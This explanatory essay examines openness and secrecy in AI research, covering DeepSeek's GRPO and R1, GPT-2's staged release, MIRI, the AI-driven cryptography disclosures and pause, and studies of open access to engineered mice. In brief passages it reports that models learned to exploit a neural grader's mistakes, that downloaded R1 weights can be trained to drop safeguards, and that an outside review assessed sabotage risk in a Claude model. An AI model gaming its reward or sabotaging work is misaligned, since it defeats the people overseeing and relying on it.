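Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Limits on the size of each update stop the model from changing too fast. If three answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success on a hard question has more influence than a routine one. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

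Shao and colleagues used GRPO on a small model with 7 billion parameters, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was useful but modest, and few readers in February 2024 could have guessed that the method would help DeepSeek match OpenAI's best reasoning model within a year.

### The R1 paper

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method, so outsiders didn't know whether they would need a model to grade each step, a search through many possible solutions, or a large collection of human reasoning to reproduce it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that a model could learn to reason without any of these.

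DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero. It started from a version of V3 that had not yet been trained on worked solutions or human preferences, and gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a computer could mark. The model had to write out its reasoning and then its answer. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following that format. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because it had found that models learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

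Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model had not learned to reason from nothing, though, because V3's original training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

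R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the same base model on a few thousand readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning, training on a further 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1, but o1 did better on a test of graduate-level science.

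DeepSeek also reported approaches that worked less well. When it applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the model reached 47.0% on AIME. The same model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate R1's answers, a technique called distillation. A university group with few chips could learn from this to try distillation first. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses R1 as a case study of how a research idea develops, and includes the failures DeepSeek recorded. Outsiders have no comparable account of how OpenAI developed o1.

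### How quickly others reproduced and extended it

Within about three months, several groups had started to reproduce R1. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists projects at Hugging Face, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as well as a Chinese-language tutorial by the volunteer group Datawhale.

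DeepSeek's 47.0% score for the 32-billion-parameter model gave other researchers a target. On March 17, 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (2025), which reached 50% from the same starting model with half as many training steps. The team also released its code and data. The same month, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reported beating DeepSeek's result with a tenth of the steps. In April, *VAPO* (2025) improved on *DAPO*.

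These groups changed much of DeepSeek's recipe. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used ordinary PPO, and *VAPO* brought back the second model that GRPO had removed. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well once DeepSeek had tuned it. GRPO made the work cheaper and easier, but it wasn't essential. DeepSeek's most useful disclosure was probably that simple rewards for correct answers were enough when used at sufficient scale. A lab could reveal that in one paragraph while keeping its code and data secret, so even partial disclosure can save others a great deal of time.

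GRPO also attracted follow-on research. It divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this step. As late as July 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) examined how the variants relate to each other.

Other groups tried to reproduce R1's smaller, distilled models. DeepSeek had not released the 800,000 training examples, so they built their own. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, collected the results. The table gives those for models with 32 billion parameters:

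| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Two projects therefore matched DeepSeek's result, one using about a tenth of the data. The comparison is slightly inexact because Light-R1 and LIMO started from a version of the model that already followed instructions. Only these two reported properly removing test questions from their training data.

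### How much of this was due to publication?

The timing appears at first to be strong evidence for openness. DeepSeek published a comparable model four months after OpenAI announced o1 without disclosing its method. Others then improved on part of DeepSeek's result within eight weeks of DeepSeek publishing its method.

The two periods aren't really comparable. Matching o1 was harder than beating DeepSeek's score with a mid-sized model, and DeepSeek had developed GRPO long before OpenAI announced o1. Other labs were also close. Alibaba had released a preview of its reasoning model, QwQ, in 2024, and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, published a paper on a similar approach the same week as R1. If DeepSeek had published nothing, researchers would probably have learned the main lesson from Moonshot within days.

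That makes DeepSeek's own contribution smaller, but it also shows that one lab's secrecy about a method matters much less when a competitor is about to publish it. Secrecy does the most harm when every lab that knows a method withholds it.

The replications also help separate the paper's effects from those of the open weights. *DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained an Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, so they mainly needed DeepSeek's description of the method. AM, Light-R1 and many similar projects used R1 to write their training examples, so they needed the model itself. Some of this work would have been impossible if DeepSeek had published a paper but kept the weights private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

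These projects were numerous but not very varied. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the new datasets covered mathematics and coding, that many took their problems from the same earlier collections, and that R1 had generated nearly all the long worked solutions. As in Boudreau and Lakhani's contest, sharing sped up work on one promising method but may have drawn some researchers away from less popular ones.

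### What the Nature version added

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on September 17, 2025, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report reprinted in *Scientific American*.

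The reviewers got DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to explain more about its data, training and safety. DeepSeek disclosed that the reinforcement learning had used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It also gave the learning rate and other settings, and warned that one of them, the limit on how far each update can change the model, had a large effect on training. DeepSeek reported that R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o in safety tests, and acknowledged that anyone who downloads the model could train it to ignore its protections.

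DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Training the V3 base model had cost about another $6 million. The $294,000 covers R1-Zero, the training data and R1 itself, but not trial runs on a smaller model, failed experiments or salaries. If final training was only about a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing costs, as it was at OpenAI in 2024, those costs would have been over $60 million, still far less than OpenAI's.

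Peer review also helped test an accusation. In January 2025, media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although its base model would have picked up AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure of this, but told *Nature*'s reporter that other labs' replications suggested the method worked well enough without copying. Outsiders can't check a closed lab's account of its training in this way.

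The journal version came out eight months after the original paper. If DeepSeek had published only then, other researchers would have waited longer for the method than under Google DeepMind's six-month embargo. Publishing a preprint first and answering reviewers later gave them the method early and still produced a more reliable account. By September, researchers had already found many of the missing details themselves, and people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

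### Why DeepSeek publishes

In July 2024, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning how to innovate. He also thought the company lost little by publishing and earned respect, which helped it attract talented people. These views would also appeal to potential recruits, but he expressed them before DeepSeek had to explain its decision to publish R1's methods.

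Some evidence suggests that publishing helped DeepSeek recruit. The first three people named on the *DeepSeekMath* paper, Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang and Qihao Zhu, did the work as interns while at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and all three later became core contributors to R1. Students need publications for their careers, so a lab that lets interns publish should find it easier to attract them. DeepSeek's expanded version of the R1 paper, posted in January 2026, marked five contributors as having left, none of them among the 18 core contributors. But openness alone doesn't keep a team together, as Meta showed when it lost its first Llama researchers.

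Publishing may also have made customers trust DeepSeek more. A foreign company might not want to send its data to an unfamiliar Chinese firm, but it can download R1 and run it on its own computers. The drawback is that other firms can host the model and sell access without paying DeepSeek.

A lab that is behind also loses less by publishing. OpenAI, DeepSeek's strongest competitor, already knew how to train a reasoning model, so it gained little from the R1 paper. The paper mainly helped other labs that were behind, such as ByteDance, and DeepSeek could then read and adopt their improvements. This explanation fits R1 well but MLA less well, because MLA was, as far as outsiders can tell, a new idea that the leading labs could have used to cut their own costs.

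DeepSeek is also an exception to the pattern at Bell Labs and OpenAI, which shared most freely in markets where they weren't competing. It published a better way to make language models even though it sells access to them.

DeepSeek could publish its methods while competing at the frontier partly because it had unusual funding. Liang also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose profits paid for DeepSeek's research, so the company didn't have to show investors a quick return from its models. Google was in a similar position in 2017, when search advertising paid for the Transformer. Liang told 36Kr that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the US ban on exporting advanced chips was. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a small number by the standards of the largest labs. The shortage gave it a strong reason to work on methods that save memory, such as MLA and GRPO. Its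 success is therefore hard to credit to openness alone, since it also had patient funding and a practical need for more efficient methods.

### What DeepSeek keeps to itself

DeepSeek withheld R1's training data and much of its training code, so *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) classes R1 as an open-weight model rather than a fully open-source one. Even after peer review, DeepSeek released only samples of its data. The *DAPO* team complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details, and had to find its own way to prevent "entropy collapse", in which a model's answers become so alike that the model can't learn from comparing them.

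DeepSeek therefore still has advantages that its competitors can't copy from a paper, such as data that took a lot of work to build. For example, to grade answers to 7,655 competition coding problems, it needed test cases that the contest websites don't release. It had a model write new ones, then checked them against correct and incorrect solutions. A competitor following this description would still have to do that work itself.

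The best Chinese open models also remain some months behind the strongest closed ones, so DeepSeek hasn't shown that a lab can publish its best methods and keep the lead. The real test would come if a Chinese lab took the lead and started earning enough from its customers to worry about being copied.

### Other Chinese labs and the events of 2026

Chinese labs don't all follow the same policy. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, which *DAPO* and most of the other replications relied on. But in September 2025 it kept the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, private and sold access. One would expect this if openness is partly a strategy for labs that need to attract users.

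DeepSeek continued to publish. In January 2026 it described Engram, a way for a model to look up stored information about common sequences of words instead of working it out each time.

The Chinese government may soon have more influence over these decisions. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of some, including core technology from large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could export others only with a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to running restricted models on computers abroad, but not to foreign customers' use of a model through an API.

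The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so DeepSeek's published methods should remain free for anyone to use. The exemption could even encourage companies to publish, since publishing a technology removes the need for a licence to take it abroad.

The draft offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a lab may still need permission the first time it releases a restricted technology. If so, officials could delay or block a paper that the lab wanted to publish. A lab might respond by publishing early, before anyone classes its work as sensitive, or by avoiding the subject.

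Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any particular country. The list isn't final, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that since October 16 companies have had to register some technology transfers in advance. It is too early to know whether officials will treat a new training method as an ordinary scientific paper or as a technology that needs a licence.

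## Withholding AI research because it could be dangerous

Competition explains much of the secrecy at Google, OpenAI and Meta, but even a lab without competitors might have good reason to keep some results private. Thieves could use a new method for breaking encryption as soon as someone published it, while banks might need years to replace their encryption. Publishing a result like this also adds to the danger by speeding up follow-on research.

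### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publication gives a result to attackers and defenders at the same time, so its effect depends on who can make better use of it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) names two relevant factors: whether an adequate defence is possible, and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the result anyway. Secrecy mainly keeps a result from defenders if attackers are about to find it themselves.

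Security researchers usually disclose software flaws because the software's maker can write a patch and send it to millions of computers within days. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume disclosure also helps defenders more than attackers in their field. If a model writes convincing fraudulent messages, for example, no patch can stop people from believing them.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race between labs closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A lab might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed its work or reduced its AI's performance.

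Suppose a hypothetical lab is 12 months ahead of its rivals and needs eight months to make its next model safe. It can finish that work and still release first. If publishing its methods cuts its lead to three months, it must either skip most of the safety work or risk releasing after its rivals.

This argument assumes that the leading lab would spend its lead on safety. There is a little evidence that one would. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. The argument is also weaker when several closed labs are about equally advanced, because secrecy then gives none of them a comfortable lead. Bostrom also considered it an advantage of openness that it makes AI harder for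 a small group to monopolise.

He distinguished between kinds of openness, and thought that openness about safety measures and a lab's goals was probably good in both the short and long term.

### GPT-2: a nine-month delay

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper on the model and released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code from the public. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

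OpenAI and several universities studied the risks of GPT-2 during the nine months of its staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports the results. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version with 774 million parameters, which had already been released. By then, withholding the full model gave the public very little protection. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. It found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the released versions.

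The apparent lack of misuse may have been because the model was too weak to be worth misusing, because the delay helped, or because misuse went unnoticed. The staged release did provide a chance to look for problems with a weaker version before releasing a stronger one.

Withholding the full GPT-2 model hindered other researchers fairly little. OpenAI had described its method, and in August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Groups without that money waited up to nine months to study the largest model. Withholding the model also gave weak protection, since anyone with $50,000 and some skill could have replicated it in private.

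A similar delay would have more effect today, because a frontier model costs far more to reproduce and its developer usually doesn't explain how to do it. The delay would therefore protect the public better but also hinder outside researchers more.

### A private research programme with nothing to sell

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how to keep highly capable AI under control. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most of its new results internal unless staff specifically decided to release them. The policy had no end date and covered research directions MIRI had begun in 2017.

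Soares feared that a better basic understanding of AI would also help people build more powerful systems. He also argued that secrecy would make his researchers more creative. Some of them avoided promising ideas because they worried about what publishing them might lead to. A private programme let them follow an idea first and consider its dangers later. If he was right, a publication restriction can encourage exploratory research inside an organisation.

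In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on these research directions and said it was considering a change of strategy. In January 2024 it put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected research on controlling AI to succeed in time.

MIRI is a useful comparison because it had no products, no release dates and little need for chips. Commercial pressure, which might explain a lack of breakthroughs at Google or OpenAI, can't explain why MIRI's secret research failed to solve the problem it was working on. Secrecy may not explain the failure either, because the problem was extremely hard and MIRI's published work from the same years, such as Scott Garrabrant's mathematics of time and causation, didn't solve it.

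The harm to other researchers is also hard to judge. If the private ideas were poor, outsiders missed little by not being able to build on them. But a record of what had failed could have saved another group from trying the same things, and outside critics might have found the flaws sooner than MIRI did.

### Anthropic and research that could speed up its rivals

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It does publish safety research. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it publicly until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. Anthropic says it chose to use the model for safety research first.

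Anthropic's policy withholds training methods from everyone else indefinitely. Outsiders don't know what is being withheld, so they can't estimate what other researchers have lost. Whether the policy slows AI development is also doubtful. Anthropic now sells some of the strongest models available, and competitors learn from each release what is possible and have more reason to spend. These releases may speed up the race more than publishing a paper would.

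Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to evidence about its own research. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR saw the redacted material and could still judge it independently, but other researchers can't check that judgement, and governments have to take METR's word on a question that matters a great deal for policy.

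### Three weaknesses in encryption, handled in three ways

In 2026, AI models became good at finding flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The labs handled some of these discoveries differently from others.

In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its model needed 60 hours to halve the scheme's effective key strength, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so attackers gained nothing. Its designers withdrew it the day after publication, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

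Anthropic's next discovery concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. It showed the work to outside cryptographers on November 16 and published it on November 30. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer even against the weakest versions of the standards. The attack improves relative to older ones as each component of the underlying mathematical structure grows. The standards fix the size of a component at 256 and become stronger by adding more components, so this advantage doesn't help an attacker much in practice. The work was still useful to defenders because it showed that the less efficient "unstructured" alternatives had resisted the same attempts.

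In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They told the US government but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries from everyone else, for an unstated period. They said the findings were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards.

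These decisions fit Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions well. The labs published when nobody used the system or the attack was too slow to be practical, and withheld their findings when the system was widely used and would take a long time to replace.

To see why it helps to tell defenders first, suppose that they need 24 months to replace a weak system and that attackers will find the weakness on their own after 12.

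| Decision | Replacement starts | Attackers have the method | Time at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Now | Now | 24 months |
| Warn defenders, withhold the method | Now | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Tell nobody | Month 12 or later | Month 12 | 24 months or more |

Defenders can act on a warning here without knowing the method, because replacements already exist. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, called for a faster switch to these replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own deadline for switching forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

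The missing details also led to speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price plunged and that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

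### The instruction to stop looking

OpenAI then reportedly went further than withholding results by restricting the research itself. On November 30, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. According to Faisal's account of the message, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and said any such work should be shared only with people who needed to know. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear how widely the instruction applies.

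Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such research and to see any important findings first.

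One argument for stopping the research is that its results could be stolen. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not broken today's encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Not developing an attack would leave nothing to steal, and the government had already warned defenders to change their systems.

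But pausing research also keeps defenders from learning what else is weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, estimates that the pause gains between a few months and a year or two, and points out that nobody will know in advance what will break, or when. Models keep improving during the pause, so whoever resumes the work may break things quickly.

How much the pause matters depends on how far behind other countries are. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lag is more likely about 12 months, in which case the pause has used up about a sixth.

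Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts caution about disclosure but objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through open scrutiny and that no country or group of labs can contain a mathematical discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no such company would agree with her. Castro adds that limits on finding flaws could leave American consumers, businesses and government more exposed (*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, 2026).

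Goldwasser's distinction matters for exploratory research. An embargo on a finished result leaves the researcher free to keep working, but Chen's instruction puts a subject off limits, and nobody can say exactly where that subject ends. OpenAI had earlier refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it must take to solve certain logic problems. CIRG notes that researchers then used the refutation to design slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM. Someone trying to obey the instruction could not easily have known to avoid working on the hypothesis. A cautious researcher might therefore avoid large parts of theoretical computer science, which has produced many of the best recent results.

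The burden would also fall unevenly. One of the Reuters sources said that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

### Can outsiders tell safety from commerce?

A lab's stated reason for withholding research is poor evidence of its motive. The GPT-4 Technical Report cites both safety and competition as reasons for withholding details. Anthropic says it doesn't want to accelerate other developers, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same thing.

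One way to judge whether an organisation withheld research for safety is to ask what it gave up. MIRI had no customers, so its secrecy was almost certainly about safety. OpenAI had no product to protect when it held back GPT-2, although its warnings brought the company a lot of attention. Anthropic probably lost an early lead in chatbots by keeping Claude private in 2022, which makes its safety motive more believable, though a young company may have had other reasons to wait. By contrast, Anthropic loses little by withholding its training methods, and doing so protects its sales. It may withhold them for safety, but doing so would also make sense if it cared only about money.

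The cryptography pause looks more like a real safety measure, since the labs give up impressive results and none of them gains an advantage over the others. But the labs acted at the government's request, so the pause is weak evidence of what they would have chosen themselves. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic stressed that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

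Another clue is who a lab allows to see the material. A lab that fears misuse can show its work to people it trusts not to misuse it, while a lab that fears competition has to worry about anyone who might later work for a rival. Fear of competition was behind the dispute in October 2026 over what outside evaluators could publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company should not edit evaluators' main conclusions before publication, and OpenAI had taken a similar position a few days later. Yet until at least October 5 both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to the sources Stan cites. They were concerned that reviewers working inside the labs would carry trade secrets to competitors. The proposals included having lab staff watch the reviewers and barring anyone from reviewing two labs at once.

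Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it removed secret details but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed.

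Terms that let a lab control what outside evaluators publish matter more than the number of affected papers suggests. If the lab withholds research for safety, those evaluators are among the few people who could confirm that the reason is genuine, but they can't do so under such terms.

### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

A lab can delay publishing a dangerous result until defenders are ready. Anthropic's cryptographers needed a delay of only two weeks for the post-quantum attack, compared with Google DeepMind's six months. Outsiders can check the purpose of such a delay, such as completing a review or repairing a system. A six-month embargo that applies regardless of a paper's contents is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a fixed period doesn't reflect how dangerous the result is.

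Sharing research with vetted people allows some scrutiny of work the public can't see. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and METR (2026) published a review that discusses what the public version leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report discloses. Readers therefore know whether the missing evidence would have changed the result, even though they can't see it.

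Such statements can miss evidence that a company leaves out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in another Anthropic report, but noted that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

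Vetting also favours people whom a lab already knows. Well-known cryptographers saw the post-quantum attack early, while a student with an unusual idea for improving or defeating it had to wait. A two-week wait does little harm, but permanently restricting access to approved readers would exclude many of the outsiders who make follow-on research valuable.

Anthropic's compromise, to publish safety research and withhold capabilities research, follows Bostrom's distinction, but the same research can advance both safety and capabilities. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make systems safer. OpenAI later used it to turn its language models into ChatGPT, which did more to speed up the AI race than almost any other product. A lab that had foreseen this might have kept the method secret, and other labs would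 then have lacked one of their main tools for making models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

CIRG asks the labs to tell cryptographers what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Few labs now provide this information. Sharing it is less risky because a list of failed attacks gives an attacker little help, and it shows everyone else which systems have earned some trust.

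## What studies in other sciences show about openness and long funding

Economists have better evidence about openness from other sciences than from AI labs, because certain events suddenly opened or closed access to results that anyone can now examine. Outsiders can't tell what other researchers would have done with the results AI labs withhold. The events in other sciences also help separate the effects of access from those of budgets and deadlines, which occur together at AI labs. For example, a 1998 agreement gave biologists free use of certain laboratory mice without changing their budgets or deadlines.

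The studies measure effects on both the amount of follow-on research and its variety, meaning how many different questions and approaches it covers. A hundred papers that all test the same small improvement add a lot of research but almost no variety. Variety matters most for exploratory research, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work.

### Difference-in-differences

Several of the studies, like the one on the 1956 decree that freed Bell's patents, use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group.

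Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company stops restricting a research tool, while a similar tool was always free:

| Papers about | Citations a year before | Citations a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newly free tool | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| The tool that was always free | 20 | 24 | +20% |

The second row suggests that the whole field was growing. If the company had changed nothing, citations to the first group would probably have risen by 20% too, from 10 to 12. They reached 15, so the estimated effect of the company's decision is a 25% increase over 12.

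The groups don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that they would have grown at the same rate without the event. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups were growing at similar rates before the event and whether anything else happened to only one of them.

### Free access to engineered mice

Scientists study cancer and other human diseases in genetically altered mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making such mice. Oncomouse methods, which came from Harvard, insert genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or another disease. Cre-lox, which DuPont invented, switches off a gene in a chosen tissue or organ.

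A university that wanted a licence had to report its experimental progress to DuPont every year, limit informal exchanges of mice and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any product of the research. Very few universities signed. Scientists could make a new mouse themselves, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

In July 1998 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, reached an agreement with DuPont that let academics use Cre-lox mice free of charge. An agreement on Oncomice followed a year later. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit supplier of research mice, would distribute both kinds.

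Scientists who use a new type of mouse usually cite the paper that first described it. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared citations to 130 papers on Cre-lox mice and Oncomice with citations to 2,041 papers on other mice. Most of the comparison papers were on "knock-out" mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah had patented the knock-out method but never enforced the patent against researchers who used it.

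After the agreements, the Cre-lox and Oncomouse papers received about 30% more citations a year than they otherwise would have. The increase was 22% in the first few years and 43% later. Citations from 50 leading journals rose by 41%, so the extra research citing them was not mostly minor.

To measure variety, Murray and colleagues asked whether the people, places and subjects in the later papers were new to each mouse:

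| Later papers counted by | New to that mouse | Already linked to that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior scientist | +38% | +13% |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Subject keyword | +26% | −7.5% |

The changes for familiar scientists and familiar keywords are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The keywords give the best evidence of greater variety. If scientists had only published more papers on the same subjects, both new and old keywords would have become more common, but only the new ones measurably did.

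The two agreements had different effects. The Jackson Laboratory had been giving out Oncomice since 1992 in defiance of DuPont, so academics could already get them, although they risked a lawsuit if they did applied work. After the Oncomouse agreement, citations from applied journals rose by 57%, and citations from basic-science journals didn't clearly change. Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get. When they became available, citations from basic-science journals more than doubled, but those from applied journals didn't increase. This suggests that exploratory research depends especially on being able to get a tool at all. But the evidence is thin, because only 28 of the papers introduced Cre-lox mice.

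The study has other weaknesses. The agreements weren't a random event, because scientists had lobbied for years for easier access, although the timing seems to have surprised people. Citations to the affected papers didn't clearly rise before the agreements, but the yearly estimates are too rough to rule out a small rise. Researchers put off by the licence had also been working on other projects, so some of the 30% may be research that moved from one mouse to another, in which case total research grew by less.

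### Did openness discourage new inventions?

In the journal version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, as they might have if free access had reduced the reward for making them. This is some of the best evidence against the argument that sharing results leads scientists to produce fewer of them.

This result applies mainly to academics, however. Scientists who developed Cre-lox mice often asked for co-authorship in exchange for the mice, so many seem to have wanted credit more than royalties. They could still get that credit under the agreements. The agreements also let DuPont keep charging companies, and *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, 2010) found no apparent effect on company patents that used Cre-lox mice. We can't tell from this result whether DuPont would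 have invented Cre-lox if it had expected to give the method away to everyone.

Murray and colleagues use a model to explain why openness helps academics in particular. Suppose a scientist who could take the next step on a project wants to do so with probability α, and otherwise works on something else. If scientists on other projects know about the work, one of them picks up a neglected step with probability φ. The chance that somebody takes the next step then rises from α to α + (1 − α)φ, or from 50% to 70% if α is 50% and φ is 40%.

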